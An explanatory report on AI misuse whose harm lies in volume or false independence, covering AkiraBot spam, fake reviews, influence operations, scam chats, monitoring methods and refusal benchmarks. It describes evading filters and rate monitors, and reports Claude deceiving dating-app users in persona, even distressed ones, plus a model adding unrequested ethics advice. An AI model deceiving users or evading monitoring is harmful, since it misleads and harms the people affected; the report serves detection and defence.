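# AI misuse in which each output is mild and the harm lies in the volume: detection and response

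## How harmless-looking messages add up to a harmful campaign

Some people use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce spam, fake reviews or invented public support in bulk. Much of that text would seem harmless on its own. The harm comes from the quantity, or from a false impression of who is writing. This is *aggregate harm*, which a campaign does as a whole and which no reader could find in any single piece of it. A campaign is a set of texts that one person or group, the operator, produces and uses for one purpose, however many accounts they use.

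The spam program AkiraBot is an unusually well-documented example because outside researchers obtained its code and logs. SentinelOne's *AkiraBot*, published in April 2025 by the security company's research arm, SentinelLABS, describes how the program worked through lists of small businesses' websites and left an advertisement in each site's contact form or chat window. The advertisements sold search engine optimisation (SEO), the service of making a website appear higher in search results, for about $30 a month. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* calls the offer a scam.

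For each target, the program copied some text from the website and sent it to GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, along with the site's name and a template. The standing instruction described the model as a "helpful assistant that generates marketing messages". The model returned a sales pitch that briefly described the business. The program then got past the site's CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out), routed its traffic through proxies (relay servers that disguise where a connection comes from), submitted the form and logged the result.

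Together, those logs list more than 420,000 different website domains as targets. The files from January 2025 record more than 80,000 domains as successfully spammed and 11,000 as failures. The operator counted a success when the form went through; how many site owners read the message, or paid, is unknown. Every version of the program used one of two OpenAI keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. After SentinelOne shared its research, OpenAI replied that it had disabled "the API key involved" and was still investigating. The earliest files date from September 2024, so the operator had been buying text from OpenAI for months, and OpenAI's reply did not mention any earlier detection of its own.

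In *OpenAI Is Taking Spammers' Money to Pollute the Internet at Unprecedented Scale*, Al-Sibai quotes one of the messages, left on a candle company's site. It begins "My name is Megan, from The Akira Team" and offers first-page rankings on Google, Yahoo and Bing from $29.99. This is probably an old message that no model wrote. 404 Media dates a pictured Akira comment to 2023, and the SentinelOne researcher Alex Delamotte told The Hacker News that the operator seems to have used "more static content" until September 2024. Using a model, the operator could open the same pitch with a compliment on the shop's candles and write a different compliment for a bakery.

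That small change makes the messages harder for a spam filter to block. Once somebody has reported a message, the simplest filters store its text, or a phrase from it, and block every later copy, so a fixed template soon stops getting through. If each message is worded differently, the filter has to go by meaning instead, and honest firms also send offers of marketing services. However the pitch is worded, it has to include a way for the customer to get in touch. The operator rotated the web address in the messages too, but SentinelOne still considered the addresses the easiest thing to block, and its published list has only 34 of them.

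### Requests, accounts and the usual safeguards

A request is an instruction that a user sends to a model, often with some material to work on. The model's output for one request is a *generation*. People who use ChatGPT type their requests by hand, but a program can send thousands through an API (application programming interface) without anybody reading the results. Batch use means submitting a long list of requests together, or having a program work through the list, as AkiraBot did. AkiraBot's control panel let the operator choose how many sites to work on at the same time.

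To use an API, a customer opens an account and receives a key, a string of characters that the customer's program attaches to every request so that the company knows whom to bill. One operator can have several accounts, each of which can have several keys. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely in Cambodia, whose operators used a cluster of ordinary ChatGPT accounts alongside one API customer's access. One account may also carry many people's requests, if its holder runs an app for the public or resells access to strangers. In a help page for API customers, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests that they assign an ID to each of their users so that they can trace a violation to an individual.

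AI companies have two standard safeguards that work on one request at a time. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Claude learns, among other things, to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content. Refusal training can work when an operator states the purpose openly. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT declined when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi.

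The other safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that reads the exchange and estimates whether it falls into a forbidden category. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation. If one flags possible spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Classifiers have become good at blocking requests where the answer itself is dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a system that refused only 0.05% of real traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours testers found no single attack that drew full answers to all eight of their forbidden questions. But a request for a friendly sales message to a candle shop contains nothing dangerous, and an honest marketer would word it the same way.

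### Volume, false independence and assembly

Mild outputs can become harmful through volume alone, and AkiraBot is a nearly pure example. Each message is openly an advertisement and takes a shop owner perhaps a minute to deal with, but tens of thousands of them burden everyone who runs a contact form. Websites can do harm by volume too. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network uncovered by DoubleVerify, a company that checks online advertising for fraud. Many of the sites used addresses whose previous owners had let the registration lapse, which gave the fraudsters the old site's history and visitors. Such scam sites predate AI, as Axios points out, but AI made them much quicker and cheaper to build.

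The output can also be an action. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the page or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with masses of worthless clicks.

Campaigns can also do harm through false independence, where one author poses as many reviewers, citizens or commentators. Readers then give the opinion more weight than they would if they knew it came from a single source. Very few messages may be involved. OpenAI found that a user connected to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, had generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six of them then appeared on X under six different accounts. On Telegram, four accounts posted comments from another such batch, and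 two of the posts quoted two of the others. Readers saw what looked like strangers reacting to each other, but one user had generated the whole exchange with a model. Social media companies use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that act together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked.

A monitor that counted messages would have had no reason to notice just six tweets. Their reach depended on who posted them and had little to do with AI. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Sometimes the operator puts the effort into one convincing *persona*, an invented person who appears to write the messages. OpenAI found 53 online articles, several of them in African news outlets, under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly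 had a PhD from the University of Bergen. It found no credible evidence that he exists.

In assembly, a user asks for harmless parts and combines them into one dangerous product. Functions that list the files on a computer, encrypt files and display a message are all routine programming, but together they are most of a ransomware program. Spam and fake-citizen campaigns rely on volume and false independence instead. Research on assembly is still relevant to detecting them, because monitors built to catch assembly have been tested under controlled conditions and have the same basic task of judging a set of requests when no single one is suspicious. The results may not carry over in full, because the parts of a malicious program differ from one another and fit together, whereas the messages of a spam campaign resemble one another. A monitor that is good at detecting one pattern may be poor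 at detecting the other.

### Who can see a campaign

The AI company, the platform that carries the messages and the recipient each see a different part of the campaign. OpenAI had the two keys and AkiraBot's prompts, in which the instruction stayed the same while the website changed. In *Understanding AkiraBot*, an analysis for a company that sells protection against bots, Kaye (2025) found no evidence that the program used the language model for anything except writing. Ordinary software solved the CAPTCHAs and disguised the traffic, so the conduct that most clearly marked the operator as a spammer never passed through OpenAI's systems.

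An AI company has to reconstruct from outside what happens to a text after it is generated. In the Rybar case, OpenAI's investigators searched the open internet for exact matches to text that ChatGPT had produced, but still could not confirm how it had reached the accounts that posted it. An AI company also cannot see what the operator does with other tools. Some weeks after the refusal, the user who wanted to discredit Takaichi asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. That user's reports also mention Chinese models running on the operation's own machines, where no AI company could monitor their use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), whose cases include comment spamming apparently from the Philippines, concedes that AI is "only one part of the overall ecosystem".

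Some campaigns contain little AI text. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America under Russian control. Much of what it published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know who they were working for.

A platform such as X or a review site doesn't have the prompts, but it has records of when each account was opened, what it posts, and when. Platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi operation's accounts within the first few days, by the operation's own count. On the review site Trustpilot, SentinelOne noticed that five-star reviewers of AkiraBot's SEO service tended to have exactly one earlier review, posted one to five days before. The reviews had similar themes but never the same wording. The researchers suspected that the operator had generated some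 of them but could not be certain. AkiraBot's sales messages, however, went to separate websites built with Shopify, Wix, GoDaddy and other services rather than to a single platform, so no one website owner could see the scale of the campaign.

Recipients usually see the least of a campaign, since most of them get one message. An organisation that receives the entire campaign sees more, and it can ask the supposed senders whether they wrote the messages, which is hard for anyone else to do. In 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air pollution regulator for much of Southern California, received more than 20,000 comments against proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Its agenda items normally draw a handful. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times report, traces the comments to CiviClick, a company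 that sells AI-assisted tools for writing to officials. The district's cybersecurity staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

Three out of five is alarming, but five replies are too few to show what share of the 20,000 letters was false, and the district drew no firm conclusion. CiviClick's chief executive says the company approached more than half a million people to gather the messages, and it is unclear what AI contributed. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, but it had also heard from a federal prosecutor who threatened a legal challenge and from many opponents at the meeting, so the headline's "swayed" overstates the evidence.

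### Accounts, rates and patterns

Account-level monitoring judges an account by all its activity over time. One example is the method of Sumers and colleagues, which Anthropic built for the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model first condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a summary of a few hundred. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on what the user seems to be doing, with references to typical interactions. If a human reviewer finds the report worrying, they check those interactions and a random sample of others. The method uses summaries because an ordinary classifier reduces each interaction to a score, and a long series of low scores does not reveal a click farm.

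Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to decide whether harm was involved, and 98% complete enough. Aggregate harm would show up in the second stage. Sumers and colleagues say the reports from that stage proved highly reliable but give no figures, so the share of campaigns the method misses is unknown. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the method had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

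Rate-based monitoring limits or flags activity by how much of it occurs in a given time. Anthropic, for example, looks for spikes in an account's activity compared with typical use. AkiraBot might not have stood out. If it made one request per target and spread them evenly from September 2024 onwards, its 420,000 targets would come to between 2,000 and 3,000 requests a day, or one or two a minute across two keys, which is fewer than plenty of legitimate software makes.

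Pattern-based monitoring looks for groups, of any size, of requests or accounts that resemble each other or act together. Anthropic has a tool that sorts conversations into clusters by topic. On the platform's side, the Trustpilot reviewers who each had a single earlier review are an example of such a pattern. AkiraBot's requests should have been easy to group because they repeated one instruction with different website names. It is harder to tell from the requests whether they were abusive, because a marketing agency writing to prospective clients would send similar ones. OpenAI said it acted because its policies forbid distributing its models' output as spam, but it could not see AkiraBot distributing the messages.

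## Deciding what to prohibit and how much harm a campaign does

OpenAI's rules cover what customers do with a text as well as what it says, so the company could cut off AkiraBot for spamming. A rule against aggregate harm has to work this way, since the text on its own is often unobjectionable. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a case in which people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients used ChatGPT to write short comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted the comments on X beside links to genuine news stories. Many real Americans hold the same view and are free to express it. The accounts deceived readers about who was speaking, which nobody could tell from a single comment. OpenAI has an obvious stake in the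 debate about data centres, but its rule would apply equally to fake accounts supporting them.

### What three AI companies forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban spam and deception, but their policies differ considerably in detail. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" in a single line, and OpenAI uses a help page to explain its separate ban on political campaigning. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a whole section on deceptive campaigns. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the shortest and oldest of the three.

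| Conduct | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Bans it by name | Bans generating or distributing it | Bans it by name, next to phishing and malware |
| Fake reviews | Does not name them; "deceit" would cover them | Names them as an example of a deceptive campaign | Does not name them; "deceptive actions" would cover them |
| One operator posing as many people | Names fake comments and other astroturfing (invented grassroots support) on its page about politics | Bans fake personas, and networks of outlets that hide a common source | Bans claiming, in order to deceive, that a human alone wrote generated text |
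| Political messages | Bans campaigning and lobbying, honest or not | Bans automated messages to voters or officials at scale that conceal their artificial origin | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes, made in order to deceive |

Anthropic's wording covers false independence best. It forbids fake personas that mislead people about, among other things, "how widely a view is held", so it applies whether one author posts seven tweets or seven thousand. Google bans impersonating "an individual (living or dead)", which seems to leave out invented people such as Dr Manuel Godsin. Google's general ban on deceptive actions would presumably still cover the articles published under his name, but someone at Google would have to argue that it does.

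None of the three bans on spam sets a numerical threshold. AkiraBot is an easy case because it had hundreds of thousands of targets. An agency that writes to 200 local shops may be doing ordinary marketing, and the policies let each company's reviewers decide where spam begins.

OpenAI's ban on political campaigning extends to messages tailored to groups of voters, even if a human checks each one before it goes out. Banning a whole type of use makes enforcement easier, because a request for campaign messages is usually easy to recognize and the company doesn't need to find out who will send them. But the ban also stops honest candidates from using the tool for this. Anthropic appears to allow a candidate's mailing that is open about its origin, so it has to find out whether a sender is hiding something, which may not be clear from the request.

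OpenAI also used to restrict whole types of product. According to the policy's change log, the company clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tweet or Instagram generators, and it required developers to register their applications until November 2022. It replaced registration with monitoring, so enforcing its rules now depends mostly on catching misuse after it has begun.

Anthropic also prohibits customers from coordinating malicious activity across several accounts or using a different account to return after a ban. These rules are useful because an AI company can often prove a breach from its own records, without knowing where the text ended up.

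### A law about who wrote the review

American law takes the same approach to reviews. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, bans buying and selling fake reviews, among other practices, in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*. As the law firm BCLP summarises it, a business may not create, buy or use reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or their experience of it. A review saying that a kettle boils quickly is therefore lawful if the reviewer bought the kettle, but unlawful if the business invented the reviewer. Under that wording, a real buyer could also use a chatbot to tidy up an honest review.

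The agency can seek up to $53,088 for each violation, according to Keller and Heckman, another law firm. If each fake review counts as one violation, a hundred of them could cost a business $5.3 million. But enforcement has started slowly. The rule took effect in October 2024, and the agency wrote to ten unnamed companies about possible violations in December 2025. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) calls this the agency's first coordinated public warning. Judging by the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), the letters gave each company five business days to name the person responsible and describe what it would do to comply.

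A rule about wording would be hard to apply in any case, because people can't tell generated reviews from real ones. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues drew 25 real reviews at random from a set of Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more. They prompted it to vary the length, use some slang and make occasional typing errors, with more errors in the two- and three-star reviews, as in the real ones. They then showed all 50 reviews, one at a time, to 288 British adults from a sample designed to match the national population by age, sex and ethnicity.

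The participants were right 50.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They accepted 64.2% of the generated reviews as real and rejected 34.2% of the real ones. More confident participants were no more accurate. The researchers also tested seven leading models of early 2025 on the reviews, three times each, and none scored above 50%. Grok-3 classified every review as real, and o1 identified only about 1% of the fakes it had written.

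The test used only 25 fakes, all from one model and for one type of product, so the exact percentages could easily change. Newer models may be better at detecting fakes or at writing them. The participants also couldn't see the reviewer's history, where SentinelOne found its clues on Trustpilot.

More importantly, the study tested whether people can recognise AI writing, while the law is concerned with whether reviewers have really used the product. A person whom a business pays to praise a kettle they have never used breaks the rule even if they write the review without AI. A perfect detector of AI text would miss that review and would flag one by an honest buyer who used AI to fix the spelling. Meng and colleagues recommend that review sites verify purchases, which would partly check whether reviewers have used the product. The shop has the records to do this, but the AI company usually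 doesn't. The study did not measure purchases, so it gives no figure for the money that shoppers lose.

### Estimating the loss

For scams, a rough estimate of the harm takes one line:

harm = messages sent × share of recipients who respond × average loss per response

In June 2026, Google sued a China-based network that it calls the Outsider Enterprise. The network distributes phishing kits, which are ready-made software for setting up fake websites that steal passwords and card details. According to Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*, Android users received 2.5 million text messages in two weeks with links to the network's websites.

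Google gives no response rate, so this estimate assumes, for illustration, that one recipient in 10,000 fell for the message. Google does mention hundreds of thousands of victims and losses in the millions of dollars. If "millions" means less than ten million, the average victim lost under $100, so the estimate uses $50. With 2,500,000 recipients, that gives 250 victims and a loss of $12,500 (2,500,000 × 0.0001 × $50). If one recipient in 1,000 fell for it, the loss would be $125,000.

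The number of messages, the only figure that anyone counted, is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Google's totals don't establish the damage either. The Hacker News (2026) reports more than 100,000 victims, while Google's own statement gives hundreds of thousands. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) notes that the complaint contains no estimate of the losses.

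The formula also leaves out the harm to people who didn't respond. If each of the 2.5 million messages took five seconds to read and delete, recipients lost about 3,500 hours in total. For a campaign like AkiraBot's, lost time may be most of the harm.

Estimating how much of the loss is due to AI is even harder. According to the Claims Journal headline, Google's Gemini model helped build the messages. But the complaint, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network*, says that the network encouraged scammers to use Gemini and similar tools "to write the custom code" for their websites. Tutorial videos showed scammers asking Gemini for code for a "gift redemption" page and importing it into the network's software. None of these reports quotes anything from the complaint about Gemini writing the messages.

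The mistake already appears in a database of AI incidents. The OECD's entry, *Google Sues Chinese Cybercrime Group for Using Gemini AI in Large-Scale Scams* (2026), has an AI-generated summary stating that the group used AI to create "fake websites and messages". Anyone adding up the harm from AI-written messages could easily include 2.5 million texts that, as far as the public evidence shows, people wrote or copied from a template.

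The harm from AI misuse is best judged by comparing the campaign with the same one run without AI. In this case the scammers would still have had the phishing kit, the phone numbers and the texts, but would have spent longer copying websites. The time they saved may have let them run more sites, but nobody has estimated how many more victims this brought them. The scam is also hard to detect by monitoring an AI company's customers, because a scammer can ask for one web page and then send any number of people to it. The company would see only a few requests for ordinary web code.

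### Scams by text message and chat

OpenAI has better evidence of a model's part in a text-message scam. It named the operation "Wrong Number" after one of the texts reached an OpenAI investigator's phone. The scammers, probably in Cambodia, offered high pay for trivial tasks such as liking posts on social media. One offer was more than $5 for a single TikTok like, although some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand. People who answered moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. The scammers eventually asked them for money, including a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, promising larger rewards.

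Most of the accounts' requests were for translation between Chinese and other languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Opening messages were a minority of what the accounts generated, and each probably went to many people at once. So the model's main effect may have been to increase the share of people who paid, more than the number of texts, by letting Chinese-speaking scammers keep up conversations in languages they didn't know. A monitor looking for bulk advertising would have found mainly translated chat. At least one request was more revealing. A user asked for an entire conversation in which several invented workers discussed their earnings, apparently to encourage the real ones.

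All three terms of the formula are unknown for this network. OpenAI says the network's true reach is difficult to quantify. It saw recruits demanding refunds, so some people had paid, but it has no count of them and no total.

More figures are available for the romance scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", but nearly all of them come from the scammers. They bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men on to Telegram, where staff and automated accounts pressed them to complete a series of increasingly expensive "missions". The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take at the end.

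OpenAI could therefore read something close to the operation's financial records. These suggested that it was working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure, and scam workers who report to a supervisor have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI's report also wrongly converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, when the sum is nearer $1,200. Using the larger number in the formula would overstate the harm tenfold.

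Outside confirmation is occasionally available. In a related scam, people posing as lawyers offered to recover fraud victims' money, and the FBI and a law firm the scammers had impersonated issued public warnings. Even then, OpenAI could not confirm what individual victims had lost.

Models also help people avoid fraud. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The comparison is of limited use here because it measures uses rather than losses. A scammer can send one generated text to thousands of people, far more than the one person a check protects.

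### Political comments and the Breakout Scale

Influence campaigns rarely take money from their audience, so there is usually no financial loss to put into the formula. Investigators look instead at how far the material spread. OpenAI's "High Five" case is a good test of what volume alone can do. Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to analyse posts about Philippine politics, suggest themes for replies and then write comments in bulk, typically of up to ten words. Most praised President Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte. The company also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches about the operation, which included statistics.

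At least thousands of the comments appeared on TikTok and Facebook. No comment that OpenAI found had ten or more replies, likes or shares, and most had none. The TikTok accounts that posted them typically had ten followers at most, and the Facebook accounts typically had no friends. The operator wanted to flood the comment sections, but on one news report it posted only several hundred of some 23,000 comments.

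OpenAI grades such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published and which runs from 1 to 6. The grade depends on how far a campaign's material travels beyond the accounts that the operator controls:

- Category 1 means activity on one platform, with little evidence that real people picked it up. The comments about data centres belong here, as do the tweets of a probably Iranian operation that typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes.
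- Category 2 means activity on several platforms, still with little evidence of that kind. High Five is an example.
- Category 3 means engagement on several platforms. OpenAI put the Rybar network's operation, which it calls "Fish Food", at the top of this category.
- Category 4 means that mainstream media carried the material. Godsin's articles reached the low end, and so did a campaign in defence of an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, because regional news sites ran some of its articles.

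The scale rightly ranks a few dozen articles in real newspapers above thousands of comments that nobody answered. It doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and it doesn't help assess a scam like Date Bait, whose victims pay in private.

On this record, a sceptic can fairly say that AI text has made little difference to influence campaigns. Most of the campaigns OpenAI describes reached almost nobody, and the company attributes the exceptions to distribution. Its best evidence is that tweets from the same Fish Food batch drew anything from 57 views to over 150,000. The accounts' followings are a more likely explanation for so wide a gap than differences in the writing, though the sample is only six tweets and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion about Date Bait, where targeted advertisements seem to have brought in the victims. The company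 has a commercial interest in finding that its model's text mattered little, but the view counts come from X.

There are two reasons to be careful with the sceptical conclusion. First, OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it caught, and it caught some of them early. Second, likes and replies are a poor measure of comments meant to make an opinion look common, because a reader can scroll past twenty of them without liking or answering any and still come away with a false idea of what people think.

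How much that matters depends on the size of the conversation. In an operation probably from China, which OpenAI calls "Sneer Review", a network posted a TikTok video that falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. The network generated 220 comments for the video, which displayed 199 in all, so one operator probably produced most of the apparent public reaction. High Five generated more comments for a single news report, but they made up perhaps 1 or 2% of the discussion.

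A campaign aimed at a public agency has an even smaller audience. In the vote on gas appliances in Southern California, a letter-writing campaign had to persuade only a few board members, and it could have done so without any social media posts that could be graded on the Breakout Scale. A resident who reads and approves a letter drafted by a model doesn't mislead anyone about who holds the view, so the harm depends on how many letters were sent in the names of people who had not agreed to them. That number cannot be determined from the district's small sample.

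The AI companies' rules classify such letters differently. OpenAI's ban on lobbying seems to rule out an organised campaign of either kind. Anthropic forbids customers from using AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, to spam government services. Its general policy also forbids sending automated messages to officials at scale, but only if the messages conceal their artificial origin. To apply that rule, Anthropic would have to know whether the finished letters disclosed that origin.

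## Testing whether refusing single requests can stop a campaign

A company that has banned spam and fake personas could try to enforce the ban by having the model or a filter decline offending requests as they arrive. If that worked, the text would never be written and nobody would have to trace it. Whether it can work depends on how much the model or filter can tell about the sender from one request and the conversation around it.

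### What one request can reveal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives a precise version of the problem. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of abuse after reading = odds of abuse before reading × (share of abusive requests that look like this ÷ share of honest requests that look like this)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose that 0.2% of requests belong to abusive campaigns, a base rate equal to odds of 1 to 499. Suppose also that a scammer asks for a friendly sales message in the same words as an honest marketer, and that this request is as common among abusive requests as among honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability of abuse stays at 0.2% however carefully anyone reads the request. A more capable model would do no better, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two senders.

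Spammers probably ask for sales messages more often than the average user does, so abuse might make up 1% of those requests. But that figure applies equally to everyone who asks for a sales message, so it doesn't help distinguish spammers from legitimate marketers.

Most filters do a little better than chance. Take an invented service that receives a million requests a day, of which 0.2% are abusive, and a filter that flags 5% of the abusive requests and 1% of the honest ones:

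| | Requests | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Honest | 998,000 | 9,980 | 988,020 |

Only 100 of the 10,080 flagged requests are abusive, a precision of about 1%. If the company refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 100 honest requests for every abusive one, and the campaigns would still get 95% of their texts. A spam program could slightly reword the refused 5% and send them again.

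Catching more of the abuse would not solve this on its own. If a filter flagged every abusive request and 1% of the honest ones, only 17% of its flags would be right. A filter has to flag abusive requests at 499 times the rate of honest ones for half its flags to be right, for example by catching half of the abuse while flagging 0.1% of honest requests. That may be achievable for requests about making weapons, which few honest people send in the same form, but it is much harder for requests that honest people send routinely.

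The argument applies only to single requests, but weak evidence from many requests by the same sender can add up. It also depends on abusive requests looking like honest ones, which has to be checked against actual campaigns.

### Dating apps that looked like roleplay

The fullest field case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States. Claude played most of the people on the apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented people talking with at least 25,000 users, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages.

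About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people whom the studio had recruited as gig workers. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do, so a suspicious user could find some proof that the app was genuine. Messages used up a quota, and users bought refills with in-app coins, so the studio had a reason to keep users talking to the fake profiles for as long as possible.

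The studio's system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives the model, resembled that of an ordinary roleplay or companion app. Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, and none of them revealed the deception or how the studio made its money. Many people knowingly pay to chat with an invented character, but the studio's advertising, which was not part of the conversations, had told its users that they were meeting real people.

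The requests differed somewhat from honest ones. The system prompt told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. These instructions were weak evidence of misuse, since an honest companion app might also tell the model to stay in character, but they probably pushed the likelihood ratio somewhat above 1. In a small number of the sampled exchanges, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on in persona. Better judgement could have changed the outcome in those exchanges, despite the limits on what the model could see. Anthropic does not give its sample size, so it is unclear how common they were.

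There was far more evidence outside the conversations. The apps contained a component that ran only while an app store was reviewing them, and the developers varied the names inside the code to hide the apps' similarity from the stores. The studio's servers made up likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Most of the accounts reached Claude through resellers in China, and Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often catch such accounts. Those measures don't require anyone to decide whether a flirtatious message is part of a fraud.

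### How often models refuse

In a controlled test, researchers write the requests themselves, so they know which ones are abusive. An early example used DisElect, a set of 2,200 requests from the Alan Turing Institute in London. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) used it to test 13 models on two schemes, spreading false information about how to vote and making up stories about British members of parliament. For each scheme, they asked for a news article, a fake account profile, a post reacting to the news and a reply agreeing with the post.

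Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some harmless questions about elections. All three models were more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one.

These models are long out of date, but the requests show why a low refusal rate is hard to interpret. One template asked only for the Twitter bio of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a named town, which a novelist could also want. Williams and colleagues do not claim that models should refuse all these requests, and suggest that companies may have to identify such misuse from patterns of activity.

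A newer test, *InfoOps Bench*, includes a better comparison with honest use. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) collected claims from media and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. They kept the claims that would do most harm if believed and excluded from the scores any that a fact-check had found true. They then asked 17 models, without saying where the claims came from, to write social media posts promoting them. A request counted as fulfilled if the post repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. As a control, they asked for posts about 50 plain facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics. The table gives results for five of those models and for GPT-5.4 Mini, an older model no longer in the main test.

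| Model | Posts promoting state-campaign claims | Posts about plain facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% |

Most of these models can clearly tell the two kinds of request apart. Every model also received the same requests, so the requests can't explain the large differences between companies. Mistral could presumably make its Ministral models much more resistant.

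If abuse is rare, most of the requests a model fails to fulfil can be legitimate, even when there is a wide gap between its failure rates on propaganda and on plain facts. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had one of the two widest gaps in the test, failed to fulfil 66% of the requests for propaganda and 4% of the requests for plain facts, a likelihood ratio of about 16. If 0.2% of requests for political posts were abusive, only about 3% of the requests it failed to fulfil would be abusive. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figure would be 0.6%. The abusive share is surely higher among requests that use claims taken straight from state propaganda. Some of the unfulfilled requests were also not refused outright. Haiku lost many of its points on plain facts because it added unwanted advice about journalistic ethics to posts it did write.

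The test also gave the models something to object to, because the propaganda made damaging claims that fact-checkers had not been able to confirm. Many campaigns don't need such claims. The comments about data centres and most of those in High Five were complaints or opinions, so a model that checked every fact would often have found nothing to correct. Even in this test, the plainest request, which asked only for a post, succeeded most often across the models.

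Refusals were much rarer in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), a study of simulated networks of AI agents. One agent had to write a post supporting a made-up claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused for 13 of 540 claims and Claude Opus 5 for 3, and the other eight models never refused. This study counted only explicit refusals, while Quelle and colleagues also gave credit for corrections and weakened claims, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the same two Claude models resisted nearly nine times in ten when the claims came from state media. They may have recognised those stories as known propaganda, which they could not do with newly invented claims.

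There is less evidence about fake reviews because refusal tests have focused on politics and false news. Meng and colleagues got a leading model to write fake reviews, but they were not testing whether it would refuse.

Campaigns can also make much blander requests than writing a post. The accounts behind the Wrong Number scam, for example, mostly asked for translations. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 1,357 texts that broke OpenAI's usage policy and asked them to do routine tasks such as translating, polishing or summarising the texts. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51% of translation requests.

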